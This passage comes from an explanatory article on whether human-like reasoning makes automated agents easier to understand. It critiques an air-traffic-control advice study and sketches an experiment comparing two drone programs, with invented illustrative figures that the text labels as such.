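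In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solutions than the personal advice was, at least on the simplest display. The personal model had evidently not captured their preferences. It rested on only six solutions per conflict, and the researchers had derived it by hand because they had too little data to train a separate model for each person. The target separation between aircraft in the optimised advice was roughly 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, where the advice also came much later.

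Controllers responded largely to that distance. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest display, those whose usual distance was close to the optimised one typically left it unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.6 nautical miles. In two of the comparisons, the first group also agreed more strongly with the statement "I can understand why the system suggested that solution". Both groups had seen the same advice on the same display, so some controllers may have been rating whether they agreed with the advice rather than whether they understood it.

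Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable and may reduce the need for transparency. The Swedish results support the first claim better than the Italian results do. Neither set shows whether controllers understood the algorithm, because that one rating was the experiment's only measure of understanding. The models also gave different advice, so controllers may have responded to the advice itself as much as to how human-like the models were.

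### A test with both parts varied

AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, reports that researchers have been exploring whether agents with a model of human cognition make better teammates than agents without one. To answer this for vehicles, an experiment would have to combine features that now appear only in separate studies.

An experiment could use the search drone with two real programs, a belief-desire-intention agent and one that scores thousands of possible routes and takes the best. Half the operators with each program would see only a map, and the other half would also see the reasons for each decision. The reasons for both programs would have to come from the same method, for example rerunning decisions as Debrief does, and the explanations would need the same format and length. Otherwise one program might seem clearer only because its explanations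 were better written.

The two drones should also be equally reliable in each condition. If both were right 80% of the time but one failed in haze and the other at random, operators would find the first easier to judge for reasons unrelated to how it makes decisions. The two programs should make the same choice in some episodes, so that any difference in operators' understanding comes from the explanations. Their choices should differ in other episodes, because an operator who can predict only the obvious moves doesn't understand the drone.

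The researchers would pause each mission and ask operators what the drone would do next. They would also count how often operators noticed its mistakes, how often they raised a false alarm, and whether they let it continue when it was right and stopped it when it was wrong. They could also collect ratings of trust and understanding, mainly to show how far the ratings differ from these measures.

Suppose the operators' predictions turned out like this (the figures are invented):

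| Program | Map only | Map and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, goals and plans | 65% correct | 80% correct |
| Route scoring | 50% correct | 80% correct |

Human-like reasoning would then help operators only when the display gave no reasons, so a designer whose display gave reasons could choose whichever program searched better. If the second program reached only 65% with reasons displayed, the human-like one would be worth having with either display.

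Each operator should work with only one program, because habits learned from one would affect predictions about the other. The experiment therefore needs many operators. If their accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 72 operators per program for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 points, at the usual 5% significance level. Finding out whether the difference depends on the display would take more operators.

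A third program could test the effect of human limits. ACT-R suits this because a researcher can switch off its forgetting without changing its rules. If operators were worse at predicting the version that forgets, the designer would know to remove the forgetting. The missions should also include a case like the missile site directly between the drone and its base. Operators who assumed that the early Munich software reasoned like a person would have wrongly expected it to plan a detour there. The same assumption would give correct predictions on easy missions, so researchers who tested only those would mistake it for understanding.
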